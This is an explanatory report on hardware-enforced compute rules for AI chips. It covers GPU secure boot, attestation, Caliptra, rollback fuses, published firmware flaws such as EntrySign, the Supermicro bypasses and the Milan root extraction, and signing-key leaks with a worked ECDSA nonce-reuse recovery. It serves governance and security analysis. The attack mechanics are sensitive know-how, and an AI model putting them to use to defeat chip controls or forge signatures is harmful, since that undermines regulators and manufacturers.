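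4. The loader sets aside memory on the GPU, copies GSP-RM into it, and checks that GSP-RM is authentic and unaltered.
5. The loader points the GSP at the first instruction of GSP-RM, which takes over.

SHA-384 works like SHA-256 but produces a 384-bit hash. RSA is a widely used signature scheme. An RSA-3072 public key consists of a 3,072-bit number *n*, which is the product of two secret prime numbers, and a small exponent *e*. To sign firmware, the manufacturer first pads its hash out to a number *m* of about the same length as *n*. It then uses a secret exponent *d* to compute the signature *s*:

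*s* = *m*^*d* mod *n*

Here "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. The chip reverses the operation with the public exponent:

*m* = *s*^*e* mod *n*

The chip then checks that *m* matches the hash of the firmware it is checking. The two exponents are chosen so that the second calculation undoes the first. The best method known for finding *d* from the public key is to factor *n* into its two primes.

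The driver supplies both the signature and the public key, so the FSP must compare that key with a value stored inside the chip, as in step 3 of the general sequence, to stop an owner from substituting their own. The Linux kernel documentation doesn't mention this comparison. However, Gu and colleagues write that NVIDIA signs the firmware and the FSP validates those signatures, which implies that the FSP can recognise NVIDIA's key.

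An owner can also change any other part of the message, but if the address is wrong or the loader has been altered, the check fails and the GPU does not start properly. The driver delivers the firmware but does not control whether the GPU accepts it.

### The longer chain on Ampere

Ampere, the generation of data-center GPUs before Hopper, takes more steps to start GSP-RM. Its small controllers can run code at different levels of trust. A controller's boot ROM has to verify the signature of "heavy-secure" code, which can access nearly everything on the chip. Heavy-secure code can then verify and start "light-secure" code, which has less access. GSP-RM runs as light-secure code.

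After a reset, a heavy-secure program called FWSEC runs on the GSP. It comes from the graphics card's own firmware storage and verifies and loads firmware for other controllers, such as the one that manages power. The Linux kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)* explains that the driver must then run FWSEC again to set aside a memory region that only heavy-secure code can access. The driver next loads another heavy-secure program, the Booter, onto a security controller called SEC2. The boot ROM on SEC2 verifies the Booter, which then verifies GSP-RM and starts it on the GSP.

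SEC2 then needs different firmware for normal operation. The server's processor cannot load this firmware because it is light-secure code, and GSP-RM has too little privilege to load it. The driver therefore makes the GSP briefly stop running GSP-RM and run a heavy-secure program, which loads the new firmware onto SEC2. GSP-RM then resumes.

On Hopper and Blackwell, the single message to the FSP replaces most of this. The owner's driver carries out fewer steps, so it has fewer chances to interfere by doing them in the wrong order or at the wrong time. That probably makes the newer chain harder to attack, but the chain also relies more heavily on the FSP, and an error in the FSP's boot ROM could undermine everything after it.

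### Where an on-chip rule would live

GSP-RM is the most plausible place to enforce a compute rule on an NVIDIA GPU. It initialises the chip and manages its resources, so it could prevent work from starting without a licence. NVIDIA can also update it with each driver release. The licence check, meter and halt in Petrie's firmware design could all run there.

GSP-RM constantly exchanges messages with the owner's driver. Gu and colleagues decoded 1,588 types of command that pass between the two. A mistake in the code that handles any of these commands could let an owner take over GSP-RM after it has passed its signature check.

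NVIDIA could instead put the licence check in the FSP, which has a narrower job and needs only one message from the driver to start the GSP. But if the FSP checked the licence and relied on GSP-RM to halt the chip, an owner who took over GSP-RM could ignore the FSP's decision, so the FSP would need its own way of stopping the chip. SEC2 is a less obvious choice because it accepts work from the part of NVIDIA's software that runs inside users' programs, whereas the GSP communicates only with the driver's kernel component.

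The rule would also have to survive changes to the GPU's settings, which are separate from its firmware. Through the FSP, a driver can read and change options that NVIDIA calls "knobs", such as memory error correction and the configuration of the links between GPUs. Each knob has an active value for the current session and a persistent value that applies from the next start. A knob would be a convenient way to switch a rule on for some customers without writing separate firmware. But the firmware's signature wouldn't protect that setting, because knobs can change without a firmware update. The FSP would have to require a signed request before changing it.

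Outsiders cannot check most of this because the firmware inside the GPU is closed, although NVIDIA has published the source code of the driver's kernel components. It is even unclear which processor does what. According to an NVIDIA talk, the FSP produces attestation reports, but the company's patents assign that job to SEC2. Gu and colleagues also found signs in the driver that SEC2 can start the GSP on Blackwell, much as the FSP does, whereas the Linux kernel documentation describes only the FSP route and states that SEC2 plays no part.

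The GPU's control registers are another gap. The server uses these small storage locations to inspect and adjust the GPU. Gu and colleagues used a program to read an H100's entire register window, about 4.2 million locations. In ordinary operation, about 8% of them returned a non-zero value. With confidential computing switched on, a mode that hides a customer's data from whoever runs the server, only 1,042 returned a non-zero value. NVIDIA has not published what most of the registers do. A GPU with a compute rule would have to block any register that could undo the rule, and at present only NVIDIA could confirm that those registers were blocked.

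### Refusing bad firmware and reporting it

Secure boot is often confused with measured boot, because in both the chip hashes each piece of firmware before running it. With secure boot, the chip refuses to run firmware that fails the signature check, whereas with measured boot it records the hash, called a measurement, and runs the firmware anyway. Attestation then passes the measurements to someone outside in a report that the chip signs. As *Securing the Boot Process* points out, the recipient learns which software is running but still has to judge whether to trust it. Many chips, including the H100, use both secure and measured boot.

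An H100's reports depend on its device identity key, a secret unique to each chip that NVIDIA burns into the fuses at the factory. NVIDIA also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine NVIDIA GPU. When the GPU starts, it combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to produce a second key pair, called the attestation key. The device identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key, and the attestation key signs the reports.

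The mixing ties the attestation key to particular firmware, so the same chip would derive a different key if it started with a different version.

To check a GPU, a user runs a program called a verifier, which follows the certificates from the attestation key to the device identity key, then through two more certificates to NVIDIA's root certificate. The driver supplies some of these certificates and could supply false ones if compromised, so the verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate. It also checks with an NVIDIA online service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the others.

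The verifier then requests the report, normally sending a random number that the chip must include so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. The report has 64 records, each containing the hash of a component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. It also identifies the driver and firmware versions. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's signed lists of correct hashes for those versions, known as reference or "golden" measurements, and compares them with the report. If any record differs from the allowed values, the check fails.

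Attestation alone cannot enforce a rule on an offline chip, because an owner who alters the firmware to ignore licences never has to send anyone a report. Secure boot stops the altered firmware from running, even in a locked building with no network connection.

Attestation is still useful to a regulator, because the regulator cannot see inside the building. The report doesn't need a live connection. An owner asking for a new licence could bring a fresh report on a memory stick, and the regulator could check three things before signing:

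- The request comes from a real chip, not from a program imitating one.
- The chip is the one that the licence will name.
- The chip runs a firmware version without known holes.

An owner can also evade attestation by leaving some chips out of the process. If an attacker takes over genuine firmware while it is running, the hashes from start-up stay the same, so attestation doesn't detect the takeover. Someone who extracts a chip's keys by physical attack can forge its reports.

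NVIDIA is now extending attestation beyond single GPUs. The Confidential Computing Summit (2026) programme lists a June talk on attesting a whole Vera Rubin rack, with its dozens of GPUs, processors and network switches, as one system. The talk also covered fleet monitoring and checks that don't go through the server's own software.

### Caliptra, an open root of trust

A government that relied on the FSP would have to trust NVIDIA's account of how it works. Caliptra is an industry attempt to build a root of trust that outsiders can inspect. It is a block of circuitry, with its own boot ROM and firmware, that a chip maker can build into a larger chip. Microsoft, AMD, Google and NVIDIA started the project in 2022, according to *Caliptra 2.1*, a Microsoft blog post (Bryankel, 2025). CHIPS Alliance, an open-source hardware group, publishes the design files and code for anyone to use. The complete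 version 2.1 takes about 1.64 million logic gates, a tiny area on a chip with tens of billions of transistors.

The CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification explains why the block belongs inside the chip. A physical attacker with reasonable skill can get around a separate security chip, for example by inserting a device on the wires that lead to the firmware's memory. Reaching a block inside the main chip is much harder.

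Caliptra's role depends on its version. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), a roadmap presentation, dates version 1.0 to February 2024 and lists identity, measurement and attestation among its functions. In this "passive" arrangement, Caliptra checks its own firmware, but the rest of the chip starts from the chip maker's boot ROM. The chip maker's code measures each piece of firmware and sends the result to Caliptra, which stores it for later reports. Caliptra can hold only eight measurements before its own firmware is running. If the chip sends more, the specification requires attestation to stay off until the next full restart.

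Passive Caliptra can therefore report bad firmware, but refusing it is up to the chip maker. The reports also depend on the chip maker's code passing on accurate measurements. The specification lists false measurements from the rest of the chip as a threat but lists no countermeasure.

Caliptra 2.0, from April 2025, added a "subsystem" mode that an offline rule would need, in which Caliptra is the root of trust for the whole chip. It authenticates its own firmware, then a signed list covering the rest of the chip's firmware, and then the firmware of the controller that starts everything else. That controller fetches the remaining firmware files and has Caliptra authorise each one.

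Both the chip's vendor and its owner must sign Caliptra's own firmware. This makes sense for a cloud company that wants to control what its machines run, but an owner who disliked a compute rule in new Caliptra firmware could decline to sign it and keep the old version.

The specification also leaves much to the chip maker, including the physical layout, analog circuits, testing after manufacture and certification. The maker is responsible for factory security, which keeps anyone from copying the chips' secrets before they reach the fuses. CHIPS Alliance expects attackers to try glitching but strongly recommends defences instead of requiring them. Attacks that remove the chip's packaging are out of scope, though an openly adversarial owner might well try them.

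### What an outside review of Caliptra found

Microsoft hired the security firm NCC Group to examine Caliptra's code in August and September 2023. *Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023) describes 30 person-days of work by two consultants on the boot ROM, the first mutable code and the main firmware. The circuit design was outside the formal scope, though the consultants referred to it where necessary. They reported 26 findings: two high-risk, five medium, six low and 13 informational.

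One of the high-risk findings was a flaw in the boot ROM that could have let unsigned firmware run. Caliptra shared a hashing circuit with the rest of the chip, and a lock was supposed to stop both from using it at once. But after the ROM checked that it held the lock, there was a gap in which the lock's status could change, and Caliptra could read the circuit's result even while the rest of the chip held the lock. Malicious code elsewhere on the chip could exploit this to make Caliptra verify a clean firmware image while loading a malicious one. This is a form of the swap that copying into protected memory is meant to prevent, except that the attacker interferes with the firmware's hash instead of the firmware itself.

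The other high-risk finding was that a command could change which measurements went into the keys of unrelated parts of the system, so an attestation report might carry a signature that didn't match its certificate.

By 13 October the Caliptra team had fixed everything except one informational item, whose risk it accepted. This was four months before the release of version 1.0, when programmers could still edit the boot ROM. If a manufacturer had already built that ROM into chips, those chips would have kept the flaw.

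Caliptra is written in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors except in blocks of code marked "unsafe". It has hundreds of these blocks, and the reviewers did not have time to examine them all. The reviewers also thought the defences against glitching were incomplete, because only parts of the boot ROM were covered and the reading of values from fuses was not protected. The Caliptra team strengthened some of these defences, but the reviewers recommended adding protection in the hardware.

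### Which AI chips use Caliptra

AI accelerators that publicly ship with Caliptra are hard to find. Bryankel reported "broad adoption" in October 2025 without naming a chip. In a white paper, AMD describes its MI455X, an AI GPU from 2026, as having a "silicon root of trust" that prevents the use of untrusted firmware, but the paper's security passage does not mention Caliptra. In a separate announcement, AMD (2026) lists secure boot among the features of the MI400 series, which includes the MI455X. The root of trust inside NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs is the FSP.

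The companies are still working on Caliptra. CHIPS Alliance (2026) listed engineers from AMD, Google, Intel, Marvell, Microsoft and NVIDIA among the speakers at an October conference with sessions on Caliptra, including one on version 2.2. Because the design is free to use, a company could have put it in a chip without saying so. A regulator wanting to rely on the design would need to ask each maker which version its chip contains and whether Caliptra runs in passive or subsystem mode.

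## What happens when correctly signed firmware has a flaw?

NCC Group found the flaw in Caliptra's boot ROM while programmers could still change the code. Flaws often go unnoticed until the manufacturer has signed the firmware and customers are running it. The chip keeps accepting the flawed code because the signature shows only who approved it.

The damage to an on-chip rule depends on where the flaw is and whether the owner can go back to it:

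- If the flaw is in the code that checks signatures, the owner can load their own firmware with the licence check cut out.
- If the flaw is in approved firmware that runs after the check, the owner can send that firmware malformed input, take it over and switch off the licence check in memory. A restart reloads the genuine code, so the owner has to repeat the attack each time, which a script can do.
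- If the manufacturer has fixed the flaw but the chip still accepts the old version, the owner can reinstall that version and use the flaw anyway.

### A signature check that accepted forgeries

Microcode is code inside a processor that determines what its instructions do, and AMD updates it with signed patches. In September 2024, Google researchers told AMD they could make its processors accept patches AMD had never signed. They called the flaw EntrySign. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025), a post to a security mailing list, quotes their explanation.

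Like a GPU, the processor hashed both the patch and the public key that came with it. But AMD did the hashing with CMAC, which is a message authentication code rather than a hash function. A message authentication code uses a secret key to turn a message into a short tag, so that two parties who share the key can detect tampering by anyone who lacks it.

CMAC cuts the message into 16-byte blocks *M*₁, *M*₂ and so on. Starting from *X*₀ = 0, it computes

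*X*ᵢ = *E*(*X*ᵢ₋₁ ⊕ *M*ᵢ)

where *E* is encryption with the secret key and ⊕ compares two blocks bit by bit, giving 1 where they differ. The last *X* is the tag, after a small adjustment to the final block. Anyone who knows the key can calculate every *X* along the way. They can rewrite the early blocks as they like, which changes *X*ⱼ₋₁ to some other value *X*′ⱼ₋₁, and then set the next block to

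*M*′ⱼ = *M*ⱼ ⊕ *X*ⱼ₋₁ ⊕ *X*′ⱼ₋₁

The encryption now receives the same input as before, so everything after that point, including the tag, comes out the same. One 16-byte block can hide any number of changes. SHA-256 has no secret key, and nobody knows of a similar trick for it.

Every processor that checks the same patches needs the same CMAC key, so extracting it from one chip defeats the check on all of them. On an old chip from Zen 1, the first generation of AMD's Zen processors, the researchers found the example key printed in NIST's publication on CMAC, which AMD kept using until at least Zen 4. With this key they forged public keys that matched AMD's stored value, and patches that matched genuine signatures. Rizzo, Janke and colleagues say in the summary of a conference talk that they could run any microcode on processors from Zen to Zen 4 and change how instructions behave. AMD added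 Zen 5 to its list of affected products in April 2025.

This attack works on every chip in the affected class. The researchers published their tools on 5 March 2025, and after that anyone with administrator rights on an unpatched machine could repeat the attack without understanding it. An AI chip with the same mistake would let its owner attack a licence check in the same way. *AMD CPU Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (2025), a notice from the server maker MiTAC Computing, repeats AMD's statement that it had received no reports of attacks. This gives a regulator little reassurance, because an owner who used such a flaw on their own chips would have no reason to report it.

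### Supermicro's three attempts at one fix

Supermicro, which builds servers, used a proper hash, but the firmware image itself specified what to hash. The flaw was in the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the motherboard that administrators use to manage a server remotely. When an administrator uploads new firmware, the controller checks its signature before installing it, using a table in the image that lists which regions the signature covers.

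*Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) describes how Binarly, a firmware security company, exploited this flaw. An attacker copies the genuine code to an empty part of the image, edits the table to point to the copy, and replaces the original with their own code. The controller hashes the copy, finds the signature valid, and installs the image. It then starts the attacker's code.

NVIDIA's security researchers had found the original flaw, and Supermicro issued a fix in January 2025. Binarly bypassed the fix and found a similar flaw in another Supermicro product, one that Supermicro documented as having a hardware root of trust. That product's controller verified only the bootloader at start-up, so it ran Binarly's altered operating-system kernel. Supermicro tightened the checks, and Binarly bypassed them again. One new check required the table to list a region covering its own location, and Binarly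 satisfied it with a region one byte long.

According to *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026), the January 2026 patches worked, after more than a year and three rounds of releases. The new code accepts an image's regions only at fixed addresses. Supermicro did not change its signing key, so the old images still carry valid signatures. The controller rejects them only because their regions happen to be at addresses the new code forbids.

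Supermicro had strong reasons to fix the flaw properly, and its customers wanted the fix. A maker of licensed AI chips would have to fix flaws properly despite owners who keep any successful bypass secret.

### Taking over approved firmware while it runs

Suppose firmware that has passed its signature check reserves 64 bytes for a message from the driver, but copies however many bytes the driver specifies. If the driver specifies more than 64, the extra bytes overwrite whatever comes next in memory, which might be the licence meter or the address of the next instruction to run. This is an out-of-bounds write, which is among the more common ways to take over a running program.

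NVIDIA's signed firmware for the DGX Spark, a desktop computer for AI developers, has had several flaws. The UAE Cyber Security Council's *Security Updates* (2025) lists 14 flaws that NVIDIA fixed in November 2025, 12 of them in a component called SROOT. The most serious let a privileged user reach protected areas of the chip. Two others were out-of-bounds writes in SROOT's firmware that could let an attacker run their own code, and another was a faulty integrity check. In August 2026, two more out-of-bounds writes in the machine's system firmware became public. INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes them in *CVE-2026-47626* (2026) and *CVE-2026-24262* (2026), and rates the first 8.2 out of 10 for severity. Both need a privileged attacker, which in ordinary security work makes a flaw less alarming, but a machine's owner already has those privileges.

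These flaws show that NVIDIA, like other chip makers, has signed low-level firmware containing serious memory errors. AMD, for example, released fixes between November 2025 and January 2026 for a flaw in its EPYC server processors, described in the bulletin *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. The flaws in the DGX Spark don't show that NVIDIA's data-center GPUs have the same ones. A reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Does DGX Spark support HW security fuses?* describes the Spark as a desktop machine for development, with different security features from the company's chips for cars and robots.

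Attackers can also target the memory chips. Rowhammer flips bits in one row of memory by reading the neighbouring rows very rapidly. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used it on an RTX A6000, an NVIDIA workstation GPU. Their program, which had no special privileges, flipped bits in the tables that determine which parts of GPU memory a program may use, and so gained access to all the GPU memory used by other programs. With that access, they stole cryptographic keys, ruined an AI model's accuracy and took over the server's operating system.

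Lin and colleagues did not target the firmware on the GPU's own controllers, so this is not yet an attack on a licence check. Their attack also worked only with memory error correction switched off, and nobody has shown it on server GPUs with stacked memory, such as the H100. But error correction slows cards like the A6000 by up to 10%, and Lin and colleagues found two cloud companies that leave it off by default. Like any defence the owner can switch off, it offers little protection against the owner.

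### Rollback protection and its limited fuses

Once a manufacturer has fixed a flaw, it needs chips to refuse the old version. Suppose a chip's fuse counter reads 7, so the chip accepts any signed firmware numbered 7 or higher. The newest release is version 9, which fixes a flaw discovered in version 8.

Suppose version 8 has a flaw, version 9 fixes it, and the chip's anti-rollback counter is at 7. Installing version 9 isn't enough, because the owner can reinstall version 8. Its signature is still valid, and the chip accepts any signed version equal to or above the counter. The counter has to be raised to 9, since at 8 the chip would still accept version 8. The chip then permanently refuses version 8, and also version 7, which may have been sound. If version 9 turns out to crash under some workload, the owner can't go back to 7 while waiting for version 10.

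If each step burns one fuse, a 16-fuse counter that reads 7 has nine fuses left. Going to 9 burns two more and leaves seven. A binary counter would need fewer fuses but wouldn't work, because going from 7 (0111) to 8 (1000) would mean resetting three burned fuses.

If the counter goes up only when a release fixes a serious flaw, 16 fuses allow 16 such updates, or about three a year over a five-year life. Fuses can also fail, so a designer might use several for each step. AMD uses three fuses each for some of its critical one-bit settings, and a 16-fuse counter built that way would allow only five updates, or one a year. Under Petrie's licensing design, the record of used licences might need to draw on the same fuses. Once the fuses run out, the chip can't be made to reject any more old versions, however serious their flaws.

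### Old firmware on AMD's Milan processors

AMD's third-generation EPYC server processor, Milan, is an example of a chip without such a counter. Its SEV-SNP feature hides a customer's data from the company running the server. The AMD Secure Processor, a small controller inside the chip, signs attestation reports that let the customer check which firmware is running. SEV-SNP is a close analogue for a compute rule because it is one of the few commercial protections that treat the machine's operator as the adversary.

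Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019), in *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, extracted the attestation keys of first-generation EPYC chips through firmware flaws that AMD had already fixed. The chips still accepted the older signed firmware, so updating them did not prevent the attack.

AMD's answer was to let old firmware run but give it a different key. Each chip has a secret root value in its fuses. To get the seed of the key for version *v*, the chip hashes the root 255 − *v* times:

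seed(*v*) = *H*^(255−*v*)(root)

Old firmware can hash its own seed to get the seeds of older versions, but it cannot reverse the hash to get a newer one. A chip rolled back to version 7 therefore can't sign a report as version 9. This protection depends on the root staying secret, and a firmware file numbered 255 would receive the root.

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted that root with software alone. They first got their own code running on the secure processor through a flaw that AMD had acknowledged in 2021 without giving details. On Milan, AMD signed firmware in its encrypted form, so anyone who could tamper with the decryption key could change what the chip ran. Shen and Qin searched for a key that turned the first four bytes of an old, validly signed bootloader into a jump instruction, which took about 2^32 attempts, usually a few minutes. The jump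 led to code they had already left in the chip's memory, because the boot ROM copies a bootloader in before checking it and doesn't erase it if the check fails. The server then started normally, with their code controlling the secure processor.

The version of the key they could reach this way was still the old one. To get the root, they used the chip's fuse controller, which blocked reading of the secret fuses but not writing to them. Shen and Qin found two methods:

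1. They could burn the hash of their own public key into an undocumented set of fuses, which made the chip trust firmware signed by them. They could then number that firmware 255.
2. They could try to blow one fuse of the secret, restart the chip and see whether its key had changed. If it had, the bit had been 0, and if it hadn't, the bit had been 1 already. Repeating this for all 256 bits gives the whole secret. AMD had designed an error check that could have interfered, but had left it disabled.

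Either way, the attacker can forge reports for any firmware version, including versions that AMD hasn't released.

AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), a security brief on the first step, calls it a legacy attack that firmware has prevented since 2021. In April 2026 AMD responded to the report about the fuses that one of its experts saw no need for action, because the attack depends on that first step. AMD is right about a machine that stays on current firmware. But Milan's boot ROM has no rollback protection for the bootloader and AMD can't change the ROM, so whoever controls the server decides whether the machine does. Each Milan chip has its own root secret, so an attacker has to repeat the attack on every chip, but doesn't need to open the case.

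### An owner who does not want the patch

A bank installs security updates to keep other people out of its servers. The owner of a chip with a compute rule may see a flaw as a way out of the rule, and so may not want the patch. An owner who refuses it loses little. *EntrySign* (2026), a page from the makers of the Ubuntu Linux system, explains that the full fix for AMD's microcode flaw comes only with a firmware update from the computer's manufacturer. Machines without that update can't load newer microcode, so they remain vulnerable but keep working on the last compatible version, from October 2025, which the operating system supplies.

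The owner doesn't have to be running the flawed version when the flaw is found. A chip on version 7 with its counter at 7 can be updated to version 8 after the flaw in version 8 becomes public, just to exploit it. Petrie points out that one bad release can stay exploitable indefinitely on chips last updated before it. For chips already sold, every release from before the licensing scheme is a bad release in this sense, because none of them checks for a licence. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of the warranty, or of easier approval for future purchases. That could persuade a cloud company that wants next year's chips, but not a smuggler, who has no warranty to lose.

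The regulator could instead issue licences that expire after a few weeks and renew them only for chips whose attestation reports show the new firmware. The report must also give the counter's value, as Petrie proposes, because a chip that runs version 9 today could otherwise go back to version 8 tomorrow.

This doesn't help against an owner who has already used the hole in version 8 to stop the meter, because that owner no longer needs a licence. The owner's engineers therefore have until the current licence expires to turn the hole into a working attack, so short licences favour the regulator. Petrie's example licence lasts just under six days, and the EntrySign researchers published their tools 78 days after AMD gave customers the fix. A regulator that learned of such a flaw first could have every cooperating chip patched before the tools appeared.

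However, the regulator doesn't always learn of a flaw first. In January 2025, before AMD and Google had announced EntrySign, ASUS mentioned the fix on a public download page, and people were soon discussing how to extract it. An owner who finds a flaw that nobody else knows about can exploit it for years, and licence terms don't help because nobody knows to demand a patch. Owners can also save up licences to give themselves more time to work on an attack.

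Expiry also lets a regulator notice chips that stop asking for licences, because they leave gaps in its records that an inspector can investigate. This matters most to an owner who cheats covertly and would want the altered chips to keep sending convincing reports. On Milan, Shen and Qin's attack would let the owner produce those reports. A regulator that relies on expiry therefore needs an attestation key that stays secure even if an attacker takes over old firmware. AMD designed its versioned keys to provide this protection.

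### Whether AI shortens the life of these locks

Finding a flaw in closed firmware mostly means reading undocumented machine code, and AI systems that can read and test code make that work easier. Shen and Qin started their attack from old AMD security bulletins, most of which describe flaws in a sentence or two, and had to reverse-engineer the firmware to work out the rest. They published a working attack on Milan's decryption flaw more than four years after the 2021 bulletin on it. An owner with both the old and the new firmware could have an AI agent compare them, find what the manufacturer changed and use that to identify the flaw.

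That is an inference about which steps take the most time. Neither Shen and Qin nor Ivanov credits AI with any of their discoveries, and the DGX Spark advisories don't describe how those flaws were found. If AI agents can do this work in days, attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes, and a one-month licence may be too long.

Manufacturers can use the same tools before they sign firmware. This helps most with the boot ROM, which they can't fix later. Binarly sells an automated scanner that recognises the Supermicro flaws in other firmware. After release, though, a flaw that defenders find gets fixed on a chip only if the owner installs the update, while the owner can search for flaws in every old version that the chip still accepts. Finding flaws faster also uses up fuses faster, unless the manufacturer holds fixes back to combine them in one update, which leaves known flaws open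 in the meantime.

A manufacturer can at least reduce the number of old versions a chip will accept. Petrie recommends raising the counter in the factory, so that a new chip refuses every earlier release from the day it is sold.

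## What happens when a signing key leaks or a signature scheme weakens?

When firmware has a flaw, the manufacturer can fix it and raise the version counter. That doesn't help when a signing key is stolen, because the chip itself is working as designed. The thief can write firmware without the licence check, give it a high version number and sign it. The chip hashes the file, finds the signature valid and the version number acceptable, and runs it.

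A leaked signing key is the most direct way to compromise a whole class of chips. An attacker who exploits a memory error needs a particular firmware version and may have to repeat the attack after every restart. A glitching attack requires physical access to the chip. Someone with the signing key needs neither a particular firmware version nor physical access, and once they have signed one altered file, anyone can copy it to every chip that trusts the key. The thief can also sell the signed file without handing over the key.

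Attestation can still expose the altered file. On an H100, the file's hash wouldn't match any of NVIDIA's reference measurements, even though its signature was valid. That would catch an owner who is cheating secretly and has to keep sending reports, provided the stolen key doesn't also cover the code that produces them. An owner willing to break the rules openly would stop reporting.

### What the loss of each key permits

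A chip with a compute rule can depend on several keys, and losing one is very different from losing another.

The manufacturer holds the firmware signing key. Whoever gets it can change anything that firmware controls, including the licence check, the meter and the halt.

A thief who steals the regulator's licence signing key can write a licence for any chip, but can't change the firmware. In Petrie's firmware design, the manufacturer can recover by shipping firmware with a new verification key for the regulator, but owners have to install it. Short licences put pressure on owners to install other security fixes, but they don't help here because an owner with the stolen key can write their own licences. In Petrie's later design, the regulator's verification key is wired into the circuit, so chips already sold would accept forged licences for as long as they work.

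Some manufacturers also encrypt their firmware to hide it from competitors and attackers. The chip has to decrypt the firmware before running it, so it must contain the decryption key, which is often the same in every chip of the model. Someone who extracts the key can read the firmware but can't make the chip accept a changed version, because the signature check is separate. However, reading the firmware makes it much easier to find flaws.

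Taking a chip apart can't reveal the signing key, because the chip holds only the verification key. Attackers have to get the signing key from the manufacturer or find a mistake in how the manufacturer used it.

### Four leaks

In spring 2023 a ransomware group called Money Message stole files from MSI, a Taiwanese maker of motherboards and laptops, demanded $4 million, and later published the files. Binarly, the firm that had broken Supermicro's fixes, found that they contained the keys MSI used to sign firmware updates for 57 products, and keys for Boot Guard, Intel's start-up firmware check, for more than 100. Intel pointed out that each PC maker generates its own Boot Guard keys, so none of Intel's own keys had leaked.

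MSI could replace the update keys by shipping new firmware. It couldn't replace the hash of a Boot Guard root key in the fuses of PCs it had already sold, and those PCs will accept the matching key for as long as they are used. MSI told customers to download firmware only from its website. That advice is sensible for owners worried about hackers, but it doesn't stop an owner who wants to install altered firmware.

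In the PKfail case, which Binarly published in July 2024, a signing key leaked without a break-in at the PC makers. UEFI Secure Boot, the check that a PC's firmware makes on the operating system's loader, depends on a master key called the Platform Key. American Megatrends, which supplies firmware to many PC makers, included a test key labeled "DO NOT TRUST" in its development kit, and several manufacturers shipped it anyway. Somebody had posted the private half of one such key on GitHub in a file with a four-character password. More than 200 models trusted that key, from makers including Acer, Dell, Gigabyte, Intel and Supermicro, and hundreds more used other test keys. The Platform Key is in rewritable memory, so a firmware update can replace it, but only if the maker still issues updates for that model and the owner installs one.

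In February 2022, a hacking group called Lapsus$ stole a large store of NVIDIA's files and demanded, among other things, that NVIDIA remove the mining limiter from its graphics cards. The files it leaked included two code-signing certificates with their private keys, which NVIDIA had used to sign Windows software, including drivers. Both certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them because it makes an exception for old drivers. Within days, other people had used them to sign malware that could target any Windows PC. Microsoft could block the certificates, but a complete block would also have stopped genuine old NVIDIA drivers, so administrators had to set rules for which versions to allow.

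The theft of NVIDIA's signing keys matters for compute rules because the company's firmware key would protect those rules, and the thieves wanted a limit on its chips removed. The stolen certificates did not approve firmware for the controllers inside its GPUs, and nobody is known to have obtained the key that does.

On the last day of 2025, someone posted what appeared to be the boot ROM keys of Sony's PlayStation 5. The keys are in the silicon, so Sony can change them only in newly made chips, not in the more than 80 million consoles it had already sold. But the keys reportedly decrypt the console's first bootloader and don't sign anything. A console needs only Sony's public key to check a signature, so its ROM has no reason to contain the private one. The leak lets outsiders read code that Sony had hidden and search it for flaws, but it doesn't let them run their own code.

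### Sony's repeated random number

In December 2010 a group called fail0verflow showed that anyone could calculate the PlayStation 3's signing keys from signatures that Sony had published.

Sony used ECDSA, the elliptic-curve digital signature algorithm. An elliptic curve here is a set of points with a rule for adding them. Everyone uses the same starting point *G*, whose multiples repeat after *n* steps. The signing key is a secret number *d* smaller than *n*, and the verification key is the point *dG*, the sum of *d* copies of *G*. Computing *dG* from *d* is quick, but nobody has published a practical way to recover *d* from *dG*.

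To sign a file with hash *z*, the signer picks a new random number *k*, calculates the point *kG* and takes its horizontal coordinate, modulo *n*, as *r*. The signer then calculates

*s* = (*z* + *r*·*d*)/*k* mod *n*

and publishes *r* and *s* as the signature. Dividing modulo *n* means multiplying by an inverse, the number that gives 1 when multiplied by the divisor. The secret *k* hides *d*, since one equation with two unknowns has no single solution.

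Sony's signing software used the same *k* every time. Two files signed that way have the same *r*, which anyone comparing them can see. Multiplying each signature equation by *k* gives

*s*₁·*k* = *z*₁ + *r*·*d*

*s*₂·*k* = *z*₂ + *r*·*d*

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes *d*:

*k* = (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/(*s*₁ − *s*₂) mod *n*

With *k* known, the first equation gives the signing key:

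*d* = (*s*₁·*k* − *z*₁)/*r* mod *n*

This takes little work, as an example with small numbers shows. Let *n* = 101, *r* = 20, *z*₁ = 50, *z*₂ = 9, *s*₁ = 19 and *s*₂ = 23. Then *z*₁ − *z*₂ = 41 and *s*₁ − *s*₂ = −4. The inverse of −4 modulo 101 is 25, because −4 × 25 = −100, which is 1 more than −101. So *k* = 41 × 25 = 1025, which is 15 modulo 101. Then 19 × 15 − 50 = 235, which is 33 modulo 101. The inverse of 20 is 96, because 20 × 96 = 1920 = 19 × 101 + 1. So *d* = 33 × 96 = 3168, which is 37 modulo 101.

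Putting *k* = 15 and *d* = 37 into the signature equation confirms the result. The inverse of 15 modulo 101 is 27, so the first signature is (50 + 20 × 37) × 27 mod 101 = 19, and the second is (9 + 20 × 37) × 27 mod 101 = 23.

In January 2011 the hacker George Hotz published the key for one of the PlayStation 3's earliest loaders. Sony had sold more than 40 million of the consoles by then. It used a firmware update to change the keys it could replace that way, and added a list of older programs that consoles should still accept. But it couldn't replace the loader in existing consoles, so only later hardware had a corrected one.

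Signers now usually calculate *k* from the signing key and the file's hash, so that different files get different values and the signer needs no random numbers. Smaller errors in choosing *k* can also expose the key. In 2024 researchers found that PuTTY, a program for logging in to remote computers, had been choosing *k* for one type of key with its first nine bits always zero. About 60 signatures were enough to recover the key.

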